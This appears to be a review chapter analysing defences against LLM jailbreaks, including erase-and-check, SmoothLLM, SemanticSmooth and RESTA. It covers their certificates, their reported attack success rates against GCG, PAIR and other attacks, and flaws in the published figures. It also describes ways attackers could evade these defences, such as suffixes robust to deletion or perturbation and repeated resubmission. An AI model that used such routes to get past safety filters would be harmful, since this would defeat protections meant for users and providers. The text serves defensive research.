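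An independent test suggests that the filter strongly affects how often erase-and-check refuses harmless prompts. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, measured refusals on the safe prompts in XSTest, which look harmful but are not. Erase-and-check raised the refusal rate from 8.0% to 46.8% with Llama 3.1 8B as the chat model, but only from 2.4% to 2.8% with Qwen3.5 4B. The same filter with the same settings would have blocked the same prompts for both models, so the filter or its settings probably changed with the model. A refusal rate of nearly half is too high for a public service, although ordinary users send far fewer borderline prompts than XSTest contains.

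If harmful prompts are rare, most blocked prompts would be harmless even with a 98% pass rate on easy prompts. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) concludes that provable defences of this type often add overhead and reduce utility, which fits these results.

### Faster versions without the certificate

Kumar and colleagues propose three cheaper procedures. All of them use the DistilBERT filter, and none has the certificate.

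RandEC checks the full prompt and a random sample of the shortened versions. With an erase length of 20 and a sample of 30%, it runs the filter on about 6 shortened versions instead of 20. It caught more than 90% of harmful requests carrying GCG suffixes of up to 20 tokens, in under 0.03 seconds per prompt. When the filter checked only the full prompt, it caught none of the requests with 20-token suffixes. RandEC can't produce more false alarms than the full procedure, because it checks only some of the same versions.

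RandEC's detection rate of over 90% is a little surprising, given that it checks only a 30% sample. For a 20-token suffix, only one of the 20 shortened versions is the original request, and RandEC picks that version 30% of the time. Most of the detections must therefore come from versions that still contain part of the suffix. GCG had optimised the suffix as a whole, so removing its last few tokens was apparently enough to stop it working. However, the attack was adapted to the filter but not to RandEC. An attacker could look for a suffix that gets past the filter at every length, and if such a suffix exists, the detection rate would fall to about 30%. The attacker could also resend the same prompt until RandEC happened to skip every version the filter would flag. The practical value of the certificate is that the full procedure has neither weakness.

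GreedyEC searches for the added tokens in rounds. In each round, it tries deleting each token of the prompt and keeps the deletion that most raises the filter's harm score. It blocks the prompt as soon as that score exceeds the filter's safe score. With nine rounds, it caught over 94% of requests with GCG suffixes of up to 20 tokens, wrongly blocked fewer than 4% of safe prompts and took less than 0.06 seconds. It doesn't assume where the added tokens are, and its running time grows only with the length of the prompt times the number of rounds. However, unlike RandEC, which approaches the certified procedure as its sample grows, GreedyEC doesn't become that procedure when run for longer.

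GradEC gives each token a number between 0 and 1 instead of simply keeping or deleting it, and multiplies the token's numerical representation inside the filter by that number. At each step, it adjusts these numbers using the filter's gradients, rounds them to decide which tokens to delete, and checks the resulting prompt. After 100 steps it caught 76% of the attacked requests, in under 0.4 seconds per prompt. On these tests it was slower and less effective than GreedyEC.

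### What the guarantee leaves out

The certificate covers requests that the filter already recognises as harmful and that the attacker has left intact. If the filter misses a plain request, as Llama 2 did 8% of the time, the guarantee doesn't apply to that request. Erase-and-check may still catch it, since the filter may flag a shortened version, but an attacker can choose requests that get through. The certified rate is an average over a fixed list of requests from AdvBench, so it doesn't measure how often the filter catches requests chosen this way.

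The length limit is just as strict. If a provider uses an erase length d of 20 and the attacker adds 21 tokens, the closest version to the original request still contains one token of the suffix, and the proof no longer applies. A handwritten template that surrounds a request with several paragraphs exceeds any limit a provider could practically use. A larger d extends the guarantee to longer suffixes, with a modest increase in computation per token, but it also causes more false alarms.

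Rewording is the more fundamental gap in the guarantee. If an attacker paraphrases P or spreads it through a story, no deletion recovers P. The procedure is then an ordinary filter applied to the prompt several times. It may still catch the attack, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that it will.

In the available tests, erase-and-check stopped most attacks but not all. In *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public benchmark for attacks and defences, it appeared to be "the most solid defense" of those compared. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports results for an erase length of 20 on four chat models. PAIR, which rewords requests, succeeded on up to 71% of requests without a defence and on at most 2% with erase-and-check. The certificate doesn't cover rewording, so the filter must have recognised the reworded prompts or parts of them. The success rate of an attack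 that combines a written template with a suffix found by random search fell from 78–93% to 8–25%. GCG's success rate fell to between 1% and 3% on three models, but it still succeeded on 17% of requests to the fourth. If that test followed the published procedure, either the filter also missed those requests in their plain form, or the suffixes were longer than 20 tokens by the filter's count. All these attacks were prepared against the undefended models, so an attacker who took erase-and-check into account might do better.

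Mia, Wu and colleagues found much less protection on Llama 3.1 8B. The average success rate across nine attacks fell from 34.0% to 21.1%. The rate fell from 40% to zero for an attack that writes requests in cipher and from 62% to 18% for one that disguises them as code, but it rose from 22% to 28% for PAIR and from 40% to 44% for TAP. Blocking prompts can't help an attack, so those small rises are presumably noise. The contrast with JailbreakBench suggests that how well the procedure stops reworded requests depends heavily on which filter it uses.

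In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tried to test the gap directly with 100 fluent jailbreaks, mostly role-play and similar framings, on six open models. The success rate was 13.33% without a defence and 13.16% with erase-and-check, whether they deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. The direction fits the theory, but the measurement is hard to rely on. They count 91 jailbreaks as missed even though every shortened version was unsafe. If "unsafe" was the filter's verdict, Kumar and colleagues' procedure would have blocked all 91.

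Kumar and colleagues suggest extending certificates to attacks that change the request itself. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) partly do this in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. Their guarantee holds if the attacker changes no more than a set number of tokens, anywhere in the part of the prompt the attacker controls. They obtain it by randomly removing tokens from many copies of the prompt. They report that the success rate of gradient-based attacks on Llama 3 fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. The guarantee covers an attacker who swaps a few words, but not one who thoroughly paraphrases the request, because that replaces most of the words.

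## Random perturbation and majority voting

Erase-and-check searches for the original request beneath the added text, while a random perturbation defence slightly damages the whole prompt and checks whether the model still complies. The best-known version is SmoothLLM, which changes random characters and takes a majority vote. In *SMOOTHLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) introduced it as the first algorithm designed to mitigate jailbreaks and claimed state-of-the-art results against four attacks. In the abstract of the journal version, *SmoothLLM* (2025), they made neither claim and reported only "improved robustness" against the same four attacks.

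### Why a few changed characters break a suffix

GCG optimises a suffix as an exact sequence of tokens. A model splits text into tokens by spelling, so changing one character can replace a token with several different ones and break the sequence GCG found. A few typos disrupt a plain request much less, because its effect depends on its meaning.

Robey and colleagues measured this with GCG suffixes for the AdvBench requests. Before any change, the suffixes succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna 13B, an open chatbot built on Llama, and on about 51% of requests to Llama 2 7B. They then altered between 5% and 20% of the characters in each suffix, in three ways:

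- Insert adds a random character after each of a random q% of the characters.
- Swap replaces a random q% of the characters with random ones.
- Patch replaces one unbroken run of characters, q% of the length, with random ones.

The success rate fell by at least half at nearly every setting. Accounts differ on how far it fell at 10%. The text of *SMOOTHLLM* reports a rate below 1% for insert and patch, but the caption of the figure it refers to reports this for swap. DebugML, the research group's blog, reports a smaller drop, of an order of magnitude, for insert and swap.

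Other measurements agree best with the blog. When Robey and colleagues ran the full defence on Vicuna with two copies and 10% of characters changed, GCG still succeeded on 39.8% of requests with patch, 19.1% with insert and 13.9% with swap. With two copies, a harmful answer gets through only if both copies produce one, so a single copy must produce one at least that often. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, later fitted curves to their own tests on Llama 2. The curves give a success rate of about 2% after 10 swapped characters and about 10% after a 10-character patch. Patch is clearly the weakest of the three, and naming it in the text was probably a mistake. The figure of 1% also looks too low for a single altered suffix. An appendix to *SMOOTHLLM* describes it as the result of running the defence with between 2 and 10 copies, so voting may have lowered the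 rates.

### From copies to one answer

A provider doesn't know whether a prompt contains a suffix, or where it starts, so SmoothLLM perturbs the entire prompt P. It works as follows:

1. Make N copies of P and perturb q% of the characters in each one independently.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Have a judge mark each answer 1 if it is a jailbreak and 0 if it isn't.
4. Set the vote V to 1 if the share of answers marked 1 is greater than a margin γ, normally one half, and to 0 otherwise.
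5. Pick at random one of the answers whose mark equals V, and return it.

The user therefore receives an answer to a slightly misspelt version of the prompt. If most of the answers are jailbroken, the user receives a jailbroken one.

The judge used for GCG helps explain why this last rule returns a flagged answer instead of withholding it. That judge checks only whether the answer contains a phrase typical of refusals, such as "I'm sorry", and marks everything else as a jailbreak, including a helpful answer to a question about cooking. A provider that withheld all flagged answers would withhold nearly everything. With this judge, the vote measures whether the model tends to refuse damaged versions of the prompt. If it does, the user gets a refusal; otherwise, the user gets a normal answer. If the judge recognised harm reliably, the provider would have no reason to return an answer from a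 harmful majority.

### The probability of a successful defence

Robey and colleagues derive the probability that SmoothLLM returns a harmless answer to a prompt with an adversarial suffix. They need an assumption about how fragile the suffix is. Write S for the suffix, G for the request before it and S′ for an altered suffix of the same length. The suffix is k-unstable if

the jailbreak with S′ fails exactly when S′ differs from S in at least k characters.

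The proof assumes that the attack fails if and only if at least k changes are made, which Robey and colleagues call a simplifying assumption. It also assumes that changing the request G makes no difference, although SmoothLLM perturbs G too.

Suppose the prompt has m characters, of which the last m_S are the suffix, and a swap perturbation picks M of the m positions at random. Let X be the number of picked positions that fall in the suffix. There are C(m, M) equally likely choices. To get X = i, the perturbation must pick i of the m_S suffix positions and the remaining M − i from the rest of the prompt, so

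Pr(X = i) = C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M).

This is the hypergeometric distribution, the same one that gives the chance of drawing i aces in a hand of cards. A random replacement can also happen to be the character that was already there. With an alphabet of v characters this has probability 1/v, which is 1% for the 100 printable characters that SmoothLLM uses. The probability α that one perturbed copy gets a harmless answer is then

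α = Σ Pr(X = i) · Pr(at least k of the i replacements differ from the original),

where i runs from k to the smaller of M and m_S.

*SMOOTHLLM* prints C(M, i) instead of C(m_S, i) in both its main text and its appendix. This must be a mistake, because the probabilities don't add up to 1 with C(M, i). Kumarappan and Mehrotra print the correct term.

The copies are independent, so the number of harmless answers among them follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin. With γ at one half, the defence succeeds if at least half of the answers are harmless:

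defence success probability = Σ C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N−t), for t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

If SmoothLLM replaces 10 characters of a 100-character prompt that ends in a 20-character suffix, the chance that no replacement falls in the suffix is 0.095, and the chance that exactly one does is 0.268. If the suffix is 2-unstable, the attack fails when at least two of its characters change. One copy is therefore harmless with probability 0.637, assuming every replacement differs from the original character, and a majority vote of five copies succeeds with probability 0.74. Replacements that happen to match the original lower these probabilities to about 0.63 and 0.73. The misprinted formula would have given about 0.10 for a single copy.

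Patch does much worse in the same example. A run of 10 characters has 91 possible positions in the prompt, and only 19 of them cover at least two characters of the suffix. So one copy is harmless with probability 19/91, or about 0.21, even though the perturbation replaces the same number of characters. A majority vote over five copies lowers this probability to about 0.06.

Voting can reduce the attack's success rate because a majority vote makes the more likely outcome even more likely. Let α be the probability that a single altered copy does not produce a jailbreak. With five copies, the defence succeeds with probability 0.94 if α is 0.8, but only 0.32 if α is 0.4. If a single altered copy is more likely than not to produce a jailbreak, a larger odd number of copies makes the defence worse. Even numbers are slightly more favourable, because a tie counts as harmless. With two copies the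 defence fails only if both answers are jailbreaks, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − α)², which is larger than α whenever α is strictly between 0 and 1. This helps to explain how one extra query could make so much difference in practice. With two copies and 10% of characters swapped, the success rate of GCG on Llama 2 fell from 52% to 3.1%.

### The guarantee depends on the attack

Whether the vote succeeds depends heavily on k. Prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, of which about 96 were suffix. Suppose that such a suffix is 8-unstable and that SmoothLLM uses ten copies. If it replaces 5% of the characters in each copy, it picks 8 positions, and the copy is harmless only if all of them fall in the suffix. That happens about 1% of the time, so the vote almost never succeeds. If it replaces 10%, it picks 16 positions, each copy is harmless with a probability of about 0.8, and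 the vote succeeds more than 99% of the time.

A provider can't determine k from an incoming prompt. It can estimate k for suffixes that researchers have already collected, but k depends on the attack, and an attacker can look for a suffix with a larger k. Robey and colleagues call their result a certificate, but it covers only attacks that are fragile enough, whereas erase-and-check covers every suffix up to a length the provider chooses. The result is more useful for choosing N and q than as a guarantee.

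### Results on the models of 2023 and 2024

Robey and colleagues tested GCG, PAIR, RandomSearch (which other papers call PRS) and AmpleGCG, a language model trained to write suffixes like those of GCG. The target models were Vicuna, Llama 2 and closed models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. All are now several generations old, so the rates shouldn't be carried over to current models.

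With swap perturbations and more than six copies, SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate to below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2 for suitable values of q. According to DebugML, Llama 2 reaches this rate at about eight copies with 15% of characters changed. Suffixes made for Vicuna also worked on some closed models, succeeding on 28.7% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 24.9% of those to PaLM 2, but SmoothLLM cut both rates to below 1%. Robey and colleagues describe the success rates of RandomSearch and AmpleGCG as near zero with the defence in place.

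These headline figures make the defence look somewhat better than it is. For the main comparison across models, Robey and colleagues tried five perturbation rates from 2% to 20% and every number of copies from 5 to 10, and reported the combination that worked best. But a provider has to choose its settings before it sees the attack. The requests were also less varied than their number suggests. Robey and colleagues count 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench that ask for nearly the same bomb-building instructions.

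A comparison with fixed settings is more informative. It used *JailbreakBench*'s standard requests, ten copies and a perturbation rate of 5%. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model | PAIR, no defence | PAIR, SmoothLLM | GCG, no defence | GCG, SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 82% | 47% | 58% | 1% |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 12% | 34% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | 50% | 25% | 1% | 0% |

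SmoothLLM nearly eliminated GCG but left PAIR with about half of its success on Vicuna and GPT-4. PAIR's prompts work through their meaning, which a few typos leave mostly intact, rather than through a fragile string. The defence's larger effect on GPT-3.5 is more surprising. The main comparison reports a reduction by a factor of 29 there, against about 6 in the table, and choosing the best settings may explain part of the gap. Small differences in the table mean little, because another table in *SMOOTHLLM* gives a different figure, 3%, for GCG on GPT-4 under what appear to be the same settings.

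The same test included a perplexity filter. It did about as well as SmoothLLM against GCG, where attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time on average, compared with 0.75% for SmoothLLM. It did worse against PAIR, which rewords the request, with an average of 35.75% compared with 21.25%. So a provider worried only about gibberish suffixes could have got similar protection from the filter without generating ten answers to every prompt.

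The judge also made some attack success rates too high. With few copies, changing 20% of the characters sometimes gave a higher success rate than changing fewer. Robey and colleagues traced this to answers saying that the prompt made no sense. These answers are harmless, but they contain none of the listed refusal phrases, so the judge marked them as jailbreaks. Robey and colleagues use the term "incoherency threshold" for the value of q at which this begins, and recommend keeping q low enough for the prompt to stay readable. The same error probably inflates some of the two-copy rates at 10%, though it is unclear by how much.

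### A test with an adapted attack

GCG needs gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the output. SmoothLLM samples at random and takes a vote, and neither step has a usable gradient. Robey and colleagues prove that SmoothLLM is not differentiable and conclude that GCG can't attack it directly. The proof doesn't rule out adapting PAIR and RandomSearch to attack SmoothLLM, because neither uses gradients of the target.

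Robey and colleagues tested an adaptive attack anyway, by running GCG against a differentiable stand-in for SmoothLLM. The stand-in perturbs the suffix's tokens instead of its characters, because changing characters can change the number of tokens, and GCG can't average gradients of different sizes across copies. GCG then searched for suffixes that worked on average over many perturbed versions. Against the real defence, with ten copies and several values of q, these suffixes were no more successful than ordinary ones.

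This is better evidence than a test with unmodified attacks alone, but it fits two different explanations. Suffixes that survive random changes may be rare or hard to find, or the stand-in may be too unlike the defence. Replacing a token doesn't change the tokens around it, whereas replacing a character can change how the model splits the surrounding text. The stand-in also leaves the request undamaged. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the record of Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks is a reason not to assume the first. Robey and colleagues report no adapted version of PAIR, RandomSearch or AmpleGCG.

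### The loss on ordinary tasks

SmoothLLM doesn't distinguish attacks from ordinary questions, so it alters characters in both. Robey and colleagues measured the effect on four benchmarks. On the one testing whether a model follows instructions exactly, performance fell roughly linearly as q rose. The other three consist of questions with fixed answers. PIQA covers everyday physical situations, OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and ToxiGen tests whether a model can identify toxic statements. The table gives accuracy with ten copies and a perturbation rate of 5%, next to the score expected from guessing.

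| Benchmark | Guessing | Model | No defence | Swap | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 50% | Llama 2 | 76.7% | 62.1% | 67.0% |
| PIQA | 50% | Vicuna | 77.4% | 66.1% | 68.7% |
| OpenBookQA | 25% | Llama 2 | 33.8% | 23.2% | 26.8% |
| OpenBookQA | 25% | Vicuna | 33.1% | 23.2% | 25.4% |
| ToxiGen | 50% | Llama 2 | 51.6% | 46.0% | 50.4% |
| ToxiGen | 50% | Vicuna | 52.9% | 48.7% | 49.3% |

Robey and colleagues call the trade-off modest but not negligible, and find the scores with and without the defence particularly close on OpenBookQA and ToxiGen. The comparison with guessing suggests a less favourable reading. On ToxiGen the undefended models were barely better than chance, so their scores had almost no room to fall. On OpenBookQA they were about 8 or 9 points above chance, and a perturbation rate of 5% removed nearly all of that margin. Of the three benchmarks, the undefended models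 did well only on PIQA, where swap perturbations removed more than half of Llama 2's margin over guessing.

The main text illustrates the loss with the PIQA scores for patch with 20 copies, which were 70.3% for Llama 2 and 71.9% for Vicuna. Swap gave 64.3% and 66.1% at the same settings. But swap protects much better than patch, so a provider can't combine swap's low attack success rates with patch's smaller losses. Lower perturbation rates reduce the loss somewhat. With 2% of characters swapped and ten copies, Llama 2 scored 66.5% and Vicuna 69.0%.

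Robey and colleagues also propose a variant meant to avoid the loss. It raises the margin γ to (N − 1)/N, so that V is 1 only if all N answers are jailbreaks. If V is 0, the variant returns the model's answer to the unperturbed prompt. They report that the variant matched the undefended model on the instruction-following benchmark and that GCG's success rate on Vicuna fell from 58% to zero.

The printed rule can't have produced that last result. A typical GCG suffix works on the original prompt and fails on most perturbed copies, so V is 0 and the rule returns the answer to the original prompt, which is the jailbreak. Applied as written, the variant would stop almost none of the attacks that SmoothLLM stops. The experiment must have used another rule, perhaps one that returns the original answer only for prompts that the vote treats as ordinary. Until the actual rule is clear, the result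 isn't good evidence that a provider can have the protection without the loss.

### A probabilistic certificate

Kumarappan and Mehrotra argue that strict k-instability rarely holds in practice. They generated GCG and PAIR attacks from 500 harmful requests, perturbed them on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B, and recorded how the success rate fell as the number i of changed characters grew. It never dropped abruptly to zero. It declined along a curve that they fit with

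success rate(i) ≈ a·e^(−b·i) + c.

The exponential shape makes sense if a suffix depends on a few critical characters and each change has the same small chance p of hitting one. The chance of missing them all after i changes is then (1 − p)^i, which shrinks exponentially. The constant c is the rate that remains however many characters change. For GCG on Llama 2 with swap, the fit gave a = 0.292, b = 0.376 and c = 0.013. With patch, the decline was slower (b = 0.112) and the remaining rate was higher (c = 0.043).

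They therefore replace k-instability with a weaker condition. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if

Pr(jailbreak | at least k characters of the suffix changed) ≤ ε.

Setting ε to 0 restores the assumption that k changes always stop the attack. The probability that one copy is harmless now has a lower bound instead of an exact value:

α ≥ (1 − ε) · Pr(X ≥ k),

with X distributed as before. This bound gives no credit for copies with fewer than k changes, although some of those will be harmless too. The probability for the vote follows from the same binomial sum. In the example with 100 characters, an ε of 5% lowers α from 0.64 to 0.61 and the success probability of a vote of five from 0.74 to 0.69. Kumarappan and Mehrotra describe the original assumption as overly conservative, but for copies with k or more changes it is too optimistic, and correcting it weakens the guarantee. It is conservative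 only about copies with fewer changes. They also give a tighter version of the bound, which adds the fitted chance of a harmless answer for those copies.

The SmoothLLM paper illustrates how a provider might use the bound with an organisation that runs Llama 2 and wants the defence to succeed against GCG at least 95% of the time. The organisation accepts an ε of 5%, which the fitted curve for swap reaches at about 5.5 changes, so k is 6. Assuming a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix, and changing 10% of the characters, the paper concludes that ten copies are typically enough. But α is at least 0.93 in this case, so by the formula two copies would already give a success probability above 99%, and ten would reduce the failures to about 2 in 100,000.

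That last number reveals a mismatch between the definition, which concerns a single suffix, and the fitted success rates, which are averages over many. If every suffix survives 5% of the time, voting makes failures extremely rare. If 1 suffix in 20 nearly always survives and the others never do, the average is still about 5%, but the defence fails on roughly that share of attacks however many copies it uses. The positive floor c is consistent with this second case, although errors by the judge could also produce a floor. Telling the two cases apart would require perturbing each suffix many times and reporting its success rate separately.

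The fitted curves are also doubtful near zero. If no characters change, swap and patch leave the same prompt, so their curves should start at the same point, but they start at 31% and 21% respectively. If the swap curve is right, fewer than a third of the suffixes worked before any perturbation. A success rate of 5% over all suffixes would then correspond to about 16% of those that worked, which are the ones that matter for a guarantee. The derivation for patch also wrongly counts runs of characters that begin in the suffix and continue past its end. No such runs exist, because the suffix is the end of the prompt.

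Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that their constants may not apply to other models or attacks, and that a provider would have to refit them for each combination of model and attack. They assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to the random copies, so an estimate of ε from existing GCG suffixes gives no bound for an attacker who selects suffixes that survive perturbation. Their condition is more realistic than strict k-instability for attacks that a provider has already collected, but it still requires the provider to know a property of the attack that it can't check when a prompt arrives.

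They found that the attack success rate fell more slowly for PAIR than for GCG and levelled off considerably higher. The bound is also harder to interpret for PAIR, because it divides the prompt into a request and a suffix, and a reworded request has no separate suffix. Changing more characters would eventually disrupt a PAIR prompt, but it would disrupt ordinary questions just as much. Robey and colleagues had suggested paraphrasing the copies instead of misspelling them. All four later worked with Ji, Hou and colleagues on perturbations that preserve a prompt's meaning, in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2025).

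## The costs and limits of random perturbation

SmoothLLM's typos are much less effective against fluent jailbreaks than against gibberish suffixes. SemanticSmooth (Ji et al., 2024; final version 2025) keeps the majority vote but has a language model rewrite each copy of the prompt instead of adding typos.

### Rewriting the copies

SemanticSmooth uses seven transformations. Three change individual words by correcting the spelling, putting every verb in the past tense, or replacing verbs and nouns with similar ones. Three more translate the prompt into French, summarise it or paraphrase it. The last reformats it with headings and lists. The target model carries out each transformation itself, following a written instruction. Its sampling is random, so two paraphrases of the same prompt usually differ. SemanticSmooth collects the answers to ten rewritten copies, uses GPT-3.5 to classify each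 answer as complying or refusing, and then takes a vote.

The best transformation depends on the prompt. Ji and colleagues point out that correcting the spelling changes much of a GCG suffix but hardly touches a PAIR prompt, which rarely contains spelling errors. A summary can remove the fictional setting that made a harmful request look acceptable, but it can also lose details that an ordinary user wanted. They therefore train a small network to read the prompt and assign a probability to each transformation. Training maximises

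E[r(harmful prompt)] + E[c(harmless prompt)],

where r is 1 if the model refuses the transformed prompt and −1 if it complies, and c is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

The table shows results for Vicuna 13B. The attack columns give success rates on 150 harmful requests, using prompts prepared against the undefended model. AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4 rates the model's answer above a baseline answer, and the instruction column measures how often the model meets exact requirements.

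| Defence | GCG | PAIR | PRS | AlpacaEval | Instructions | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 93.7% | 94.7% | 86.9% | 46.8% | 68.4% |
| SmoothLLM, 10% swap | 2.7% | 50.0% | 57.3% | 58.7% | 18.7% | 25.6% |
| Summaries only | 5.3% | 26.7% | 32.0% | 63.1% | 29.1% | 58.4% |
| SemanticSmooth, equal probabilities | 8.7% | 46.7% | 47.3% | 68.2% | 30.7% | 56.9% |
| SemanticSmooth, learned probabilities | 4.0% | 22.0% | 28.7% | 84.4% | 44.2% | 67.4% |
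| Erase-and-check | 1.3% | 15.3% | 4.7% | 62.8% | 22.9% | 28.6% |

The improvement depends on which kinds of rewriting are used. When SemanticSmooth chose among them with equal probability, it stopped PAIR little better than SmoothLLM did. A vote over ten paraphrases let through 44.0% of PAIR attacks, compared with 42.0% for an older defence that paraphrases the prompt once and takes no vote. Summaries did much better, and the learned network kept most of their protection while barely reducing performance on ordinary tasks. SmoothLLM's 25.6% on PIQA is far below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, so it presumably often chose neither.

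There are some reasons to discount these figures. Ji and colleagues trained the network on GCG prompts, PAIR prompts and prompts from the instruction benchmark, and the test prompts for these were different but of the same kinds. The PRS, AlpacaEval and PIQA columns are fairer tests, and SemanticSmooth did well on those too. GPT-3.5 was also the judge both inside the defence and in scoring the attacks, so a harmful answer that it mistook for a refusal could pass the vote and then count as a success for the defence. The method also needs a model that can follow the rewriting instructions. On Llama 2, the instruction score fell from 44.7% to 31.1%, which Ji and colleagues attribute to unfaithful rewriting.

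A side experiment suggests that seemingly meaningless adversarial suffixes carry some meaning. When Vicuna paraphrased 100 prompts with GCG suffixes, 17 paraphrases dropped the suffix, but the other 83 turned it into a recognisable instruction, such as to use a certain tone or output format. People shown one of the model's answers and two of these paraphrases picked the matching one 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Paraphrasing a suffix can therefore produce a fluent jailbreak, which may be why ten paraphrases still let through 15.3% of GCG attacks.

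PAIR's success rate against SemanticSmooth was higher when it adjusted its prompts to the defended system than when it used prompts prepared in advance, at 36.0% compared with 22.0% on Vicuna and 22.0% compared with 6.7% on GPT-3.5. But PRS did worse when it was adapted, at 22.7% compared with 28.7% on Vicuna. An attacker who knows more shouldn't do worse, so the adapted search was probably too weak. Success rates without a defence also differed greatly between the two tests. On Llama 2, PAIR succeeded on 83.3% of requests in one and 19.3% in the other.

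Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* while testing a competing defence. Their DR-Smoothing adds random noise to characters or words, then applies one of the seven SemanticSmooth transformations. On Vicuna 7B, PAIR's success rate was 98% without a defence, 52% with SmoothLLM, 22% with SemanticSmooth and 20% with DR-Smoothing. The defences gave weaker protection against AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that combines several jailbreak strategies. Its success rate on Qwen2.5 7B was 60% without a defence, 53% with SmoothLLM, 46% with SemanticSmooth and 38% with DR-Smoothing.

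The "guaranteed" in the title of Lin and colleagues' paper refers to a theorem about voting. A vote over N copies stops an attack with probability at least 1 − ε if the chance α that a single copy gets a refusal satisfies

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N).

With ten copies and ε at 5%, the theorem's bound requires α to be at least 0.89. By the exact binomial sum, an α of about 0.70 is enough, although Lin and colleagues call the bound tight. More importantly, the theorem has the same gap as the SmoothLLM certificate, because it doesn't establish whether α reaches either value for a given attack.

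### Tests on newer models

Most of this evidence comes from models released in 2023. Pratap and colleagues tested the defences on six open models, including Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and Granite 4.1, using their 100 fluent jailbreaks. Neither defence reduced the average success rate, which was 13.3% without a defence, 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 16.0% with SemanticSmooth. However, four of the models refused all 100 prompts without a defence, so only Phi-4 and Granite 4.1 could show an improvement.

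SmoothLLM raised the jailbreak success rate on Phi-4 from 24% to 38% and lowered it on Granite from 56% to 49%. SemanticSmooth raised it on both models, to 32% on Phi-4 and 62.5% on Granite. Pratap and colleagues suggest that character noise leaves the meaning of a jailbreak intact but disturbs the surface features the model learned to refuse. Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, studied 17 models and likewise found that random changes to a prompt can weaken a model's refusals.

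The rise on Phi-4 is weaker evidence than it seems. Pratap and colleagues report a p-value of about 0.03, but they made 30 such comparisons and did not correct for multiple comparisons. Erase-and-check can only block prompts, so it cannot itself raise the success rate, yet the rate on DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0% to 11% with it in place. If chance or judging errors can produce that 11-point rise, they might also explain the 14-point rise on Phi-4. The safer conclusion is that there was no clear benefit.

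Self-denoised smoothing hides 30% of the words in each copy and asks the model to fill the gaps before answering. It halved the jailbreak success rate on Granite, from 56% to 28%, a drop that seems large enough to be a real effect. On Phi-4, however, the rate rose from 24% to 36%. Pratap and colleagues argue that the visible words of a role-play prompt largely determine the missing ones, so the model tends to rebuild the jailbreak.

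These attackers didn't adapt to the defences, and the prompts were already public, so developers may have trained some of the models to refuse them. There appear to be no published tests of SmoothLLM, SemanticSmooth or similar schemes on the leading closed models of 2025 and 2026.

### The price of each copy

With ten copies, SemanticSmooth generates ten rewritten prompts in addition to the ten answers that SmoothLLM needs. Ji and colleagues timed both on Vicuna 13B with GCG prompts. On one graphics processor, an answer took 0.71 seconds without a defence, 7.76 with SmoothLLM and 51.38 with SemanticSmooth. Rewriting probably took most of SemanticSmooth's time because the prompts were much longer than the refusals that followed.

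With four processors, the times fell to 0.24, 0.62 and 3.41 seconds. SemanticSmooth became 15 times as fast, which is more than four processors alone can explain, so each processor must also have handled several copies at once. Running copies in parallel shortens the wait, but the provider still has to do the computation, most of it for harmless prompts.

Using fewer copies saves computation. Lin and colleagues found that DR-Smoothing with two copies cut GCG's success rate on Llama 2 from 49.4% to at most 1.0%, and took 1.6 seconds, compared with 7.7 for ten copies. But GCG's suffixes are gibberish, which almost any disturbance breaks, and the vote counted a tie as a refusal. The times also look incomplete. A single answer took 0.7 seconds, so ten answers would take about 7 seconds, which leaves very little time for the rewriting.

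### Noise inside the model

RESTA, short for Randomized Embedding Smoothing and Token Aggregation, avoids both rewriting the prompt and generating ten full answers. Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, add noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts tokens before processing them. In the version that did best against PAIR, an embedding e becomes

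e′ = e + z · e/‖e‖,

where ‖e‖ is the length of e and z is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. This stretches or shrinks the embedding without turning it sideways. Hase and colleagues chose this form because the direction may carry much of a token's meaning.

RESTA makes ten noisy copies of the user's text and leaves the system prompt alone. The model predicts the next token of the answer from each copy. RESTA takes the most common prediction as the actual token and adds it to all ten copies before the next round. After 20 tokens, the noise stops and the model finishes the answer from the original prompt and those 20 tokens. This relies on the fact that a chatbot's answer usually continues as a refusal if it begins as one.

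RESTA needs no judge and much less computation than generating ten full answers. For a 300-token answer, it generates 10 × 20 + 280 = 480 tokens, compared with 3,000 for SmoothLLM with ten copies. It still has to process the prompt once for each copy, so the saving is smaller when prompts are long and answers are short.

Hase and colleagues tested RESTA on Vicuna 13B with attack prompts from *JailbreakBench*. The table gives the results for noise along the direction of the embedding. A dash marks a combination missing from their summary of results.

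| Defence | GCG | PAIR | AlpacaEval | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 84.1% | 61.5% | 47.0% |
| SmoothLLM, 10% swap | 7% | 65.8% | 27.8% | 24.0% |
| RESTA, σ = 0.4 | – | 50.0% | 60.5% | 44.4% |
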